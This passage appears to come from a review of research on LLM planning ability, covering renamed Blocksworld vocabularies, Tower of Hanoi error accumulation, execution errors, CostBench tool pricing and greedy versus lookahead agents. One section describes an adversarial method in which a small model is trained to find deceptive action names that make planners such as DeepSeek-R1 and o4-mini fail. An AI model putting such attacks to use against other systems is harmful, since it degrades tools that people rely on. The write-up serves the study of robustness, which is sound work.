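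The model lost seven tasks in each group of domains, falling from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If recognition explained the good results, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good but not conclusive evidence against simple recall, because the model could apply a method it learned from a familiar puzzle without naming the puzzle in its working.

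Another experiment renamed the vocabulary gradually. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing a larger share of the action and property names with meaningless tokens each time:

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

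With only 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring columns mean little, but the overall fall from 27 solved tasks to 16 is fairly convincing. The model never declined to answer, but its plans increasingly contained badly formed actions or actions the rules didn't allow. Qwen 2.5 is an old model without long reasoning, so its drop of 27 percentage points is a poor guide to current models.

### Searching for names that break a planner

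Some vocabularies may be much harder for a model than random names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to find them. The small model proposes a full set of deceptive names, a program inserts them into a task, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to solve it. The small model is rewarded when the plan fails, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. Another model reads the reasoning behind failed plans and provides hints about which names caused trouble. A conventional solver confirms that every renamed task still has a solution.

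Obadinma and Zhu then tried the names on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. They deliberately chose easy tasks. In Go To Object the model has to reach a particular object on a grid, and in Unlock it has to fetch a key and open a door. These are the success rates when the model gets a single attempt:

| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Names from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
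| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70%, fits Unlock, where both models lost about 83% of their successes, but the drop varies a lot between tasks. On Go To Object, o4-mini lost 40%. In Blocksworld, random words hurt o4-mini almost as much as the names from the search.

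Feedback also restored much of the lost performance in some tasks. When R1 had up to three tries, with a checker's comments in between, it solved 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with the harmful names, compared with 92% with the original names. On Unlock, it reached only 27% with the same feedback.

Obadinma and Zhu's attack is compatible with the results of Corrêa and colleagues, because a model can handle most vocabularies and still fail on a few that somebody has searched for. Performance on typical names matters more for ordinary use. The worst case matters when an opponent can choose the names, or when the question is whether the model works from the rules alone, which the two attacked models clearly don't. But R1 lost 41% of its successes when Corrêa and colleagues used random strings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Obadinma and Zhu did not attack, lost only 6%. The attack therefore provides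 little evidence about the models that handle renaming best.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked R1 to work out what each harmful name stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and when they put its translations back into the tasks, it planned well again. They suggest that R1 struggles to interpret the names and plan at the same time. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble with Mystery Blocksworld.

On Go To Object, R1's reasoning contained an average of about four self-corrections, such as "wait", when it was given the sets of names that almost always broke its plans. With the sets that rarely did, it contained about 34, in reasoning that was nearly as long. The harmful names seem to have kept the model from noticing its mistakes, as one would expect from semantic interference, but a count of words like "wait" is only a rough measure of checking.

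### Illegal actions in failed plans

A plan can fail because it leads to the wrong outcome or because it includes a step the rules forbid. *Testing the Planning Claims* distinguishes these failures in four older models without long reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models read descriptions of 50 small tasks in ordinary language, and each action was checked against a PDDL version of the task that the models did not see. GPT-4o did best when prompted to think step by step, solving 78% of the 40 solvable tasks.

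Of the failed plans for those 40 tasks, 89% contained an illegal action, and few were legal throughout but missed the goal. Among the successful plans, 83% had the shortest possible length. This pattern suggests trouble keeping track of the state, such as which hand is free or where a truck is. However, some plans with an illegal step may not have reached the goal even if that step had been allowed.

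Letting the models check the current state did not help in another version of the test, where they acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt. The models could check the state at any time but did so before only 7% of their actions, and the best success rate fell to 40%. The new format did not make the tasks harder in principle, because the models could still have planned everything first and then carried out the plan, as they had in the original test.

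In 360 attempts at tasks with no solution, the same models identified the task as unsolvable only 32 times (9%). Recognising an impossible goal requires considering everything that could happen from the starting state, so checking whether the next action is legal doesn't help much.

There is some evidence that these are separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave small open models 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Some asked which actions are legal now or what an action changes. Others asked whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts must become true in every valid plan. The statistical model with the best balance of fit and simplicity has two abilities, and a correct answer requires both:

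probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and the function σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 27%. Raising the first factor to 1 would increase that chance only to 30%.

Larger models and models that reasoned longer were better at checking single steps but hardly better at judging what is reachable. If this also holds for the strongest models, long reasoning may have produced more valid plans mainly by removing illegal actions. That is uncertain, because the largest models in the study have only 27 billion parameters, and answering questions about a task is different from making a plan for it.

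### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch. This always works but can take far more moves than necessary. If a tower of 100 blocks is correct except for the top one, this method still takes the whole tower apart and rebuilds it.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. Their tasks start with several towers, and the goal is to stack certain target blocks on each other in a given order. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. In the standard tasks, no tower contains more than one target. The shortest plan then has a simple formula, where a target's depth is the number of blocks on top of it:

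optimal cost = sum of 2 × depth over the target blocks + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Suppose one target is under three blocks and the other is under one. Moving the three blocks to the table takes six actions, and moving the single block takes two. Placing one target on the other takes two more, for a total of 10. No plan can be shorter, because all four covering blocks and one of the targets have to move.

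The study has three standard sets of tasks. One has a single target and ever taller towers, one has more and more targets, and one increases everything at once. In a fourth set, each tower contains two targets. Bohnet and colleagues write that models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision", but they also report that Gemini solved only 21% of the standard tasks with many targets optimally. The tables in their appendix explain the difference:

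| Set of tasks | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans | Optimal, of all tasks | Optimal, of valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 27% | 100% |
| More targets, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 21% | 64% |
| Everything increases | 33 | 16 | 16 | 48% | 100% |
| Two interleaved targets per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10% | 28% |

The 21% is a share of all tasks, including those for which Gemini found no valid plan, while the claim of near-perfect precision is only about the valid plans. Across the three standard sets, 38 of 43 valid plans (88%) were optimal. But "near-perfect" is too strong for the standard set with many targets, where five of the 14 valid plans were too long, one of them 70% longer than necessary. The paper's text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets with many targets, but its tables give 33% and 36%.

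Counting only the shortest plans can also understate a planner's ability. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote every task as a puzzle about changing the links in a graph, to remove the familiar language of blocks and towers. Gemini found about as many valid plans as before, which suggests that it did not depend on that language. In the set with many targets, seven of its graph plans were exactly two actions too long, including one that had 768 actions where 766 would have been enough.

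Many of the failures look like mistakes in carrying out a good plan. The appendix lists 20 failed plans for the tall towers, and 10 of them have exactly the optimal number of actions. A model with the wrong strategy would rarely match that number by accident, so the model more likely chose the right sequence of actions and got a block wrong. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, and its failures cluster at high token counts. Both facts fit a model that works through the plan one step at a time and eventually makes a mistake, as models also do in long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

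On the set with interleaved targets, by contrast, the strategy itself gets worse. The planner can save two actions by moving a target straight onto the goal tower, but only if it uncovers the target at the right moment. Otherwise it has to put the target on the table first. Gemini's suboptimal plans are mostly 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It found optimal plans for 28 and 72 towers, the longer of them with 788 actions, so it can sometimes find the better strategy, but not reliably.

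### The planners' time limit

Bohnet and colleagues also ran two classical planners. LAMA solved 24 of the 174 tasks, compared with Gemini's 61. The other planner, which guarantees shortest plans, solved only one. They conclude that classical planners reach a firm limit beyond which the language model can still solve some tasks.

However, the planners had only 60 seconds per task. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of a different set of 45 Blocksworld tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. At 47 tokens per step, Gemini's longest optimal plan in the set where everything increases would have required about 25,000 reasoning tokens, which probably took more than a minute to produce. A fair comparison would give both sides the same time or the same amount of computation.

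LAMA also did better on the interleaved tasks than the paper suggests. With eight towers, LAMA found the optimal plan of 84 actions, while Gemini needed 110. With ten towers, LAMA needed 106 and Gemini 132. Gemini's plans are shorter only from 12 towers upwards, although Bohnet and colleagues write that LAMA's are consistently less efficient.

### Why the formula weakens the evidence

A formula for the length of the shortest plan is useful for grading, but it exists only because the standard tasks contain no difficult choices. The planner clears each target and then stacks the targets in order, and any plan that does this without wasted moves is optimal. A short program could solve all of these tasks, at any size. Gemini's success shows that it can find and follow an efficient method, but the tasks never require it to compare plans.

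Blocksworld becomes harder when blocks occupy each other's destinations. Suppose block A sits on C and block B sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can move directly to its destination, so one has to be put on the table first. The shortest plan therefore takes six actions, instead of the four needed if both could move directly.

A large task may have many such conflicts, and setting one block aside can resolve several of them. Finding the shortest plan means choosing the right blocks to set aside. Putting every block on the table first avoids this choice but gives up the shortest plan. Many practical tasks, such as finding the most efficient sequence of tool calls, also involve choices that affect each other.

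An exact planner can find the length of the shortest plan when no formula gives it. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) use one to grade tasks with added constraints, such as a door that must stay locked throughout. In one example, the constraints lengthen the shortest plan from four actions to 14 because the agent has to take a detour. Mantenoglou and colleagues explicitly ask for an optimal plan in their prompt, whereas Bohnet and colleagues ask only for a correct one in the prompt they print.

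In Blocksworld, the share of tasks that OpenAI's o3 solved optimally fell quickly as the number of constraints rose:

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans by o3 | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

More constraints also made the shortest plans longer, so some of the decline may come from execution errors. With ten constraints, most of the models failed to find even a valid plan for most of the tasks. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

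DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces show one reason shortest plans are hard to find. R1 looked ahead, went back over its choices and divided the task into smaller goals. But it generally found one valid plan and then tried to shorten it, instead of developing several plans and comparing them. Shortening a plan can remove a detour, but it may never lead to a shorter plan that begins differently.

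## Tower of Hanoi: finding a plan or carrying it out

Many of Gemini 3 Pro's failed Blocksworld plans looked like good plans with a slip in them. The Tower of Hanoi is good for studying such slips because its solution method is famous and stays the same however long the puzzle gets. The puzzle starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

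To move n discs, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc to its destination, and finally move the n − 1 discs on top of it. The smaller stack moves twice, so the number of moves is

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Three discs take seven moves, ten take 1,023 and 20 take more than a million. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't make the method harder to find.

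### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
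| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks |

A simulator checked every move. The main comparisons were between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1, which uses long reasoning, and its chat counterpart V3, which does not. Each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per try.

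On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. These models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most runs were far below the token limit. The drop in length was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

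Shojaee and colleagues then put a solving algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They conclude that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The algorithm test separates planning from execution only for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the supplied procedure is a blind search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so a failure could come from either planning or execution.

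### The replies

Critics objected that the models ran out of room to answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disc solution takes about 10,000, and the prompt asks for the full list of moves in the working as well as in the answer. With 12 discs, two copies would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. They also point out that the collapse begins at seven or eight discs, and that with ten discs the first wrong move typically comes at around move 100, long before the tokens run out. This is a good answer to the objection for the sizes where the collapse begins, but 12 discs still looks like too many to fit within the limit.

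*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Those with six or more pairs used a boat that held three people, which is too small for that many pairs to cross. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped these puzzles, but reply that most models already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution.

A third objection was that a model should be allowed to answer with a program, since a few lines of code can print the Tower of Hanoi solution for any number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one would not show whether a model can reason through the steps. They compare this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. Their reply is fair if the question is what a model can do in its own text. But a model that can write the program already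 has a method for solving the puzzle, so its failure to list 1,023 moves is poor evidence that it cannot find a plan.

Other critics blamed the randomness in how models choose tokens, since a long list gives many chances for an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but not slips in general, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

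### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes a run of H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which half of all runs succeed:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

That is about 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9%. In the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these success rates:

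| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model is equally accurate on every move, adding a disc roughly squares its success rate, because the solution takes about twice as many moves. A graph of success rate against the number of discs then appears to show a sudden collapse, even though accuracy per move hasn't changed. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs, a model can average only about one error per 1,476 moves.

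*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. Models have to list the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs randomly labelled so that a memorised solution doesn't help. The prompt includes a rule for choosing which disc to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form, counted from the right. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. Even though the models don't have to find a plan, their accuracy collapses on long lists, and the shape of the decline fits small random errors accumulating.

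However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. With eight discs, the first error typically came at around move 40, which implies an error rate of about 1.7% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. With 12 discs, Claude sometimes failed before move 50, even though it had got past move 100 with ten. The error rate therefore seems to be higher from early on in larger puzzles, perhaps because the model has more nested stacks to keep track of. The model may also have memorised the short solutions.

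Small errors adding up over many moves explain the River Crossing results even less well. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time should complete 11 moves in about 90% of its tries. Yet models that could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong in River Crossing as early as move 4. They probably failed to plan around the rule about agents or to check that their moves followed it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

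### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models in Apple's study had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it out. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that lists many five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total after both words is −28.

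Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without any working, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn. Its error rate on the first step was much lower than that, so the rate must have risen during the run.

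The rise could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, so a model's own mistakes can become distractors in a long task. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

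By contrast, Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate at turn 100 whether or not every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start each turn more or less afresh.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even large models could not get past six. With long reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. But addition is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, since a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, while each move in the puzzle depends on the position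 left by the previous move.

### The claim of a ceiling at 19 to 31 steps

Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, which training could change. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that the transformer design itself limits how many exact steps a model can carry out, and that accuracy falls to one half somewhere between 19 and 31 steps.

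In the main task, the model has to put a row of up to 16 items in order by swapping neighbours. The row 3 1 4 2 5, for example, takes three swaps. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the row one step closer to the goal, so the task needs almost no planning. The difficulty is keeping track of the row. Of twelve models, Qwen-2.5-7B fell to half accuracy first, at 19 swaps, and o3-mini last, at 31. On rows that needed more than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time.

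Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the run goes on. For GPT-4o, it starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of d correct steps in a row is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which reaches one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35.

Guo and colleagues obtained both values by fitting the formula to GPT-4o's results. The formula therefore describes where GPT-4o fails, but it doesn't show that a better model must fail there too. If both error terms were 100 times smaller, the same formula would put the halfway point at about 353 steps. The theory gives no reason why the error rate cannot fall, so it doesn't establish a true ceiling. They estimate that a single layer of attention in a model of GPT-4o's size could carry about 18,000 bits of information, while a row of 16 items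 needs only 44. They also measured how attention spreads over more tokens as the working gets longer, but this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the relevant tokens, which they did not measure.

The paper's other evidence is that training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on rows that needed more than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that this is one small model and a modest amount of data. The limit does vary between models, since the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 28 swaps, compared with 20 for Llama-3.1-8B.

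The results also depend on the choice of models and settings. The newest of the twelve models was Claude Opus 4.5, and the set did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium or default effort, and they describe the resulting horizons as lower bounds. They also capped the visible answer at 8,192 tokens, but this probably had little effect, since only 12 of the 2,880 failed answers they sampled were cut off or timed out.

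The long valid plans by GPT-5 and Gemini are strong evidence against 31 steps as a limit on everything such models do. A model with an even chance of completing 31 steps and a constant error rate would complete 310 steps about once in 1,000 tries, and even less often if its error rate rose along the way. The comparison is not exact, because many planning tasks repeat a simple pattern and need less bookkeeping than a row of 16 items.

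*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis with the same main title, presents the range of 19 to 31 as a 95% prediction interval across twelve architectures. But 19 and 31 are the lowest and highest values that Guo and colleagues measured in twelve particular models, so they are a poor basis for predicting the value for another model.

### Handing the steps to a tool

Guo and colleagues also gave the models a program that finds the shortest sequence of swaps. Success on the longer rows rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The models still made mistakes in calling the program and copying its answer, and the smaller models made more.

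The program takes over both planning and execution, so the improvement does not measure execution errors alone. But since this task needs so little planning, most of the improvement probably comes from better execution. A tool that only applied a swap and displayed the new row would test this directly. Such a tool might help less than hoped, since older models rarely checked the state of a planning task even when they could.

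Another remedy is to correct errors at every move. Suppose a system queries a model three times for each move and takes the majority answer. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most about 0.0003% of the time. The length at which half of all runs succeed then grows from 693 moves to about 231,000.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from many model calls that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. A single run with an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would have had practically no chance of doing the same.

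The timing of the correction seems to matter. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on final totals barely increased the number of words a model could add up. If most complete runs contain a mistake somewhere, their totals will mostly be wrong in different ways, so voting can do little to correct them.

*LEAD* (2026) describes a compromise between solving a puzzle in one long run and making a separate call for every move. The prompt supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model makes as many moves as it can, then continues from the latest position in a new prompt. It records the position after every move, so the researchers can tell a wrong choice of move from a mistake in updating the position.

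### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Three of the puzzles also appear in Apple's study:

| Puzzle | Results |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solve levels 1 and 2. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 avoid collapse. |
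| Checker Jumping | Several models collapse at level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasts longest. |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro hold up throughout. The others often collapse from level 2 onwards. |

River Crossing is the most informative of the three puzzles because its solutions are short and the older models seemed to fail at planning or rule-checking. The two strongest models seem to have mostly overcome these failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested in both studies, was again among the models that broke down early.

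The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to interpret because the token budget may have caused some of the collapses. Utsho and colleagues record a collapse whenever a model does not produce a complete, readable answer within its budget. The length of the answer doubles with every disc, but they did not raise the budget for harder levels. GPT-5 Pro's results are consistent with this explanation. It collapsed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi but reached level 6 in a logic puzzle whose answer, a list of true and false values, is much shorter.

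Utsho and colleagues expect a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and they take the sudden drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But by their own formula for compounding errors, a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would also drop suddenly in the Tower of Hanoi. The shape of the curve therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model is following the algorithm or relying on shortcuts. All six models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably fail only at higher levels.

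## Cheapest routes: agents that choose one step at a time

An agent that uses paid tools, such as web searches or database queries, should finish its task without spending more than necessary. CostBench, a travel-planning benchmark that Qian and colleagues released in November 2025, scores an agent on whether it gets the right result, how much it overspends and whether it takes exactly the cheapest route.

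### Travel planning with priced tools

In each CostBench task, an agent has to find one item, such as a hotel or a restaurant, that fits a user's preferences. It has to record the preferences, search for candidates, filter them in several rounds and pick one, always in that order. Each step has its own tool, at a random price between 15 and 25 units. Bundled tools cover several consecutive steps in one call, but none covers the whole task. A bundle costs the sum of its steps' prices, plus or minus a small random amount.

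At each boundary between steps, the agent can end a bundle or continue it, so a task with n steps has 2^(n − 1) − 1 routes, which is 15 for five steps and 127 for eight. For comparison, Qian and colleagues ran a greedy rule that always takes the tool with the lowest price per step.

| Model | Right result, 5 steps | Average overspending, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 8 steps |
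|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.002 | 96% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 0.015 | 84% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 0.078 | 60% | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 91% | 0.066 | 54% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 0.108 | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89% | 0.130 | 33% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% | 0.200 | 18% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 0.239 | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.228 | 14% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.303 | 10% | – |
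| Greedy rule | – | 0.269 | 11% | 3% |

The overspending figures exclude runs with repeated or unnecessary calls. Several models did about as badly as the greedy rule. Qian and colleagues also counted how many added, removed or swapped tool calls it would take to turn each route into the cheapest one. By that measure, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B were slightly further from the optimum than the rule.

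This does not show that the models were choosing greedily, because two different methods can do equally badly. The greedy rule is also a weak standard, because it finds the cheapest of the 15 routes only 10.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for picking at random. Suppose the first two steps cost 16 and 24 units separately, and a bundle of both costs 39.8. The bundle saves 0.2 units, but it costs 19.9 per step, so the rule selects the first step alone for 16 and then the second for 24. The rule's choices depend mostly on the basic prices, which are the same on every route.

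A five-step task costs about 100 units, so even Llama overspends by only about 0.3%. When Qian and colleagues made the price differences between routes larger, the models found the cheapest route more often. Many of the errors therefore seem to be failures to tell nearly equal totals apart, which would hardly matter in practice.

CostBench also tests foresight less than it seems to, because the prompt includes instructions to list every route, add up the prices and choose the lowest total. Models that listed a larger share of the routes did better, and every model listed a smaller share as the tasks grew longer. A model that lists 60 of 127 routes and picks the cheapest of them has failed to follow the procedure it was given.

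### Prices that change midway

In another version of the test, something changes partway through the task. A tool may stop working, the user may want something else, some bundles may disappear or all the prices may change. The agent then has to find the cheapest way to finish from that point.

Price changes hurt performance most, lowering GPT-5's rate of cheapest routes by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest setting with price changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 35% of the time. A broken tool lowered the two models' rates by about 5 to 10 points, even though it changed the best route more than new prices did. This is likely because the agent gets an error message when a tool breaks but has to notice new prices by itself, although the prompt tells it to check for changes at every step. These failures are more worrying than the small overspending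 in the static test because they suggest that models keep following an old plan after the facts behind it have changed.

### A trap with two moves

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, from early 2026, gives a more general explanation for poor planning. It models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores each available action by how good it looks now and picks the highest-scoring one, like the van driver who looks only at the next road.

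Suppose an agent has to find the official language of the country where a certain composer was born. It searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link names a relation, such as "country of birth". From the composer, it can follow either of two links:

| First link | Score now | What the second move leads to | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages spoken | 0.9 | The composer's own languages, a dead end | 0 |
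| Country of birth | 0.4 | The country's official language | 100 |

The question is about a language, so "languages spoken" looks more relevant. A greedy agent follows it and gets nothing.

The first of the paper's three propositions generalises this example. For any score that ranks one action above another, and any reward M, however large, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M. In the proof, the reward M can be reached only by taking the action with the lower score.

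The second proposition concerns beam search, which keeps several partial routes and drops the rest. A beam that keeps two routes would still have both links after the first move. But if the composer's page had two more misleading links with scores above 0.4, the beam would drop "country of birth" before the search could follow it. Enough such links would cause this at any fixed beam width.

The remedy in the third proposition is lookahead. The agent tries out each action and adds its reward to what the next move would earn. In the example, it compares 0 + 0 with 0 + 100 and chooses correctly. So in some environments, every policy based only on the immediate score earns nothing, while a policy that looks one move further earns the maximum.

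Lookahead has its own worst case, since a reward can lie just beyond the point where the agent stops looking. If an agent looks k moves ahead in a task of H moves, and the largest reward for a single move is R, its loss in the worst case is at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three moves ahead in a task of 21 moves can therefore miss five of the largest rewards.

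### The graph-search experiment

The researchers tested whether real agents fall into such traps by having Llama 3.1 8B search a knowledge graph to answer questions. They gave it a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They changed only the rule for choosing moves, keeping the model and the scores the same.

They defined a trap as a first move with one of the highest immediate scores that makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when a better move is available. They also recorded when the agent first left every optimal route, and how often it still reached the answer after that:

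| Rule for choosing moves | Fell into a trap on the first move | Average position of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into traps even more often than the greedy rule, although it answered more questions correctly overall.

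The researchers also forced the first move. After a correct first move, all the rules they compared performed equally well, which is good evidence that the opening choice explains most of the difference between the rules. All of them failed after a trap, but this result is less informative because the definition of a trap includes moves that make the answer unreachable under any rule.

FLARE is the paper's own lookahead method. At each step, it has a language model propose up to eight moves and then simulates 16 possible routes, each up to three moves long. A language model compares the routes and scores each one as a whole. FLARE assigns each route's score to every move along it, makes the first move with the highest average score and then plans again from the new position. Replanning after every move limits the damage from an inaccurate score.

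Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, FLARE was about 12 percentage points more accurate than the greedy rule on each of three question sets. On the hardest set, the greedy rule scored 59.8%, short lookahead 66.5% and FLARE 71.8%. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the greedy rule in five of six comparisons. FLARE uses far more computation per move, but it also beat beam search and short lookahead when all three had the same total number of tokens.

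### Whether reasoning models are greedy

The propositions are correct, but they apply only to agents whose scores ignore later consequences. A reasoning model could write, "If I follow the country of birth, the next link gives its official language," and then rate that link highest. It would still choose the highest-scoring action, but the score would include the lookahead. An experiment with a small model from 2024 cannot show whether reasoning models do this.

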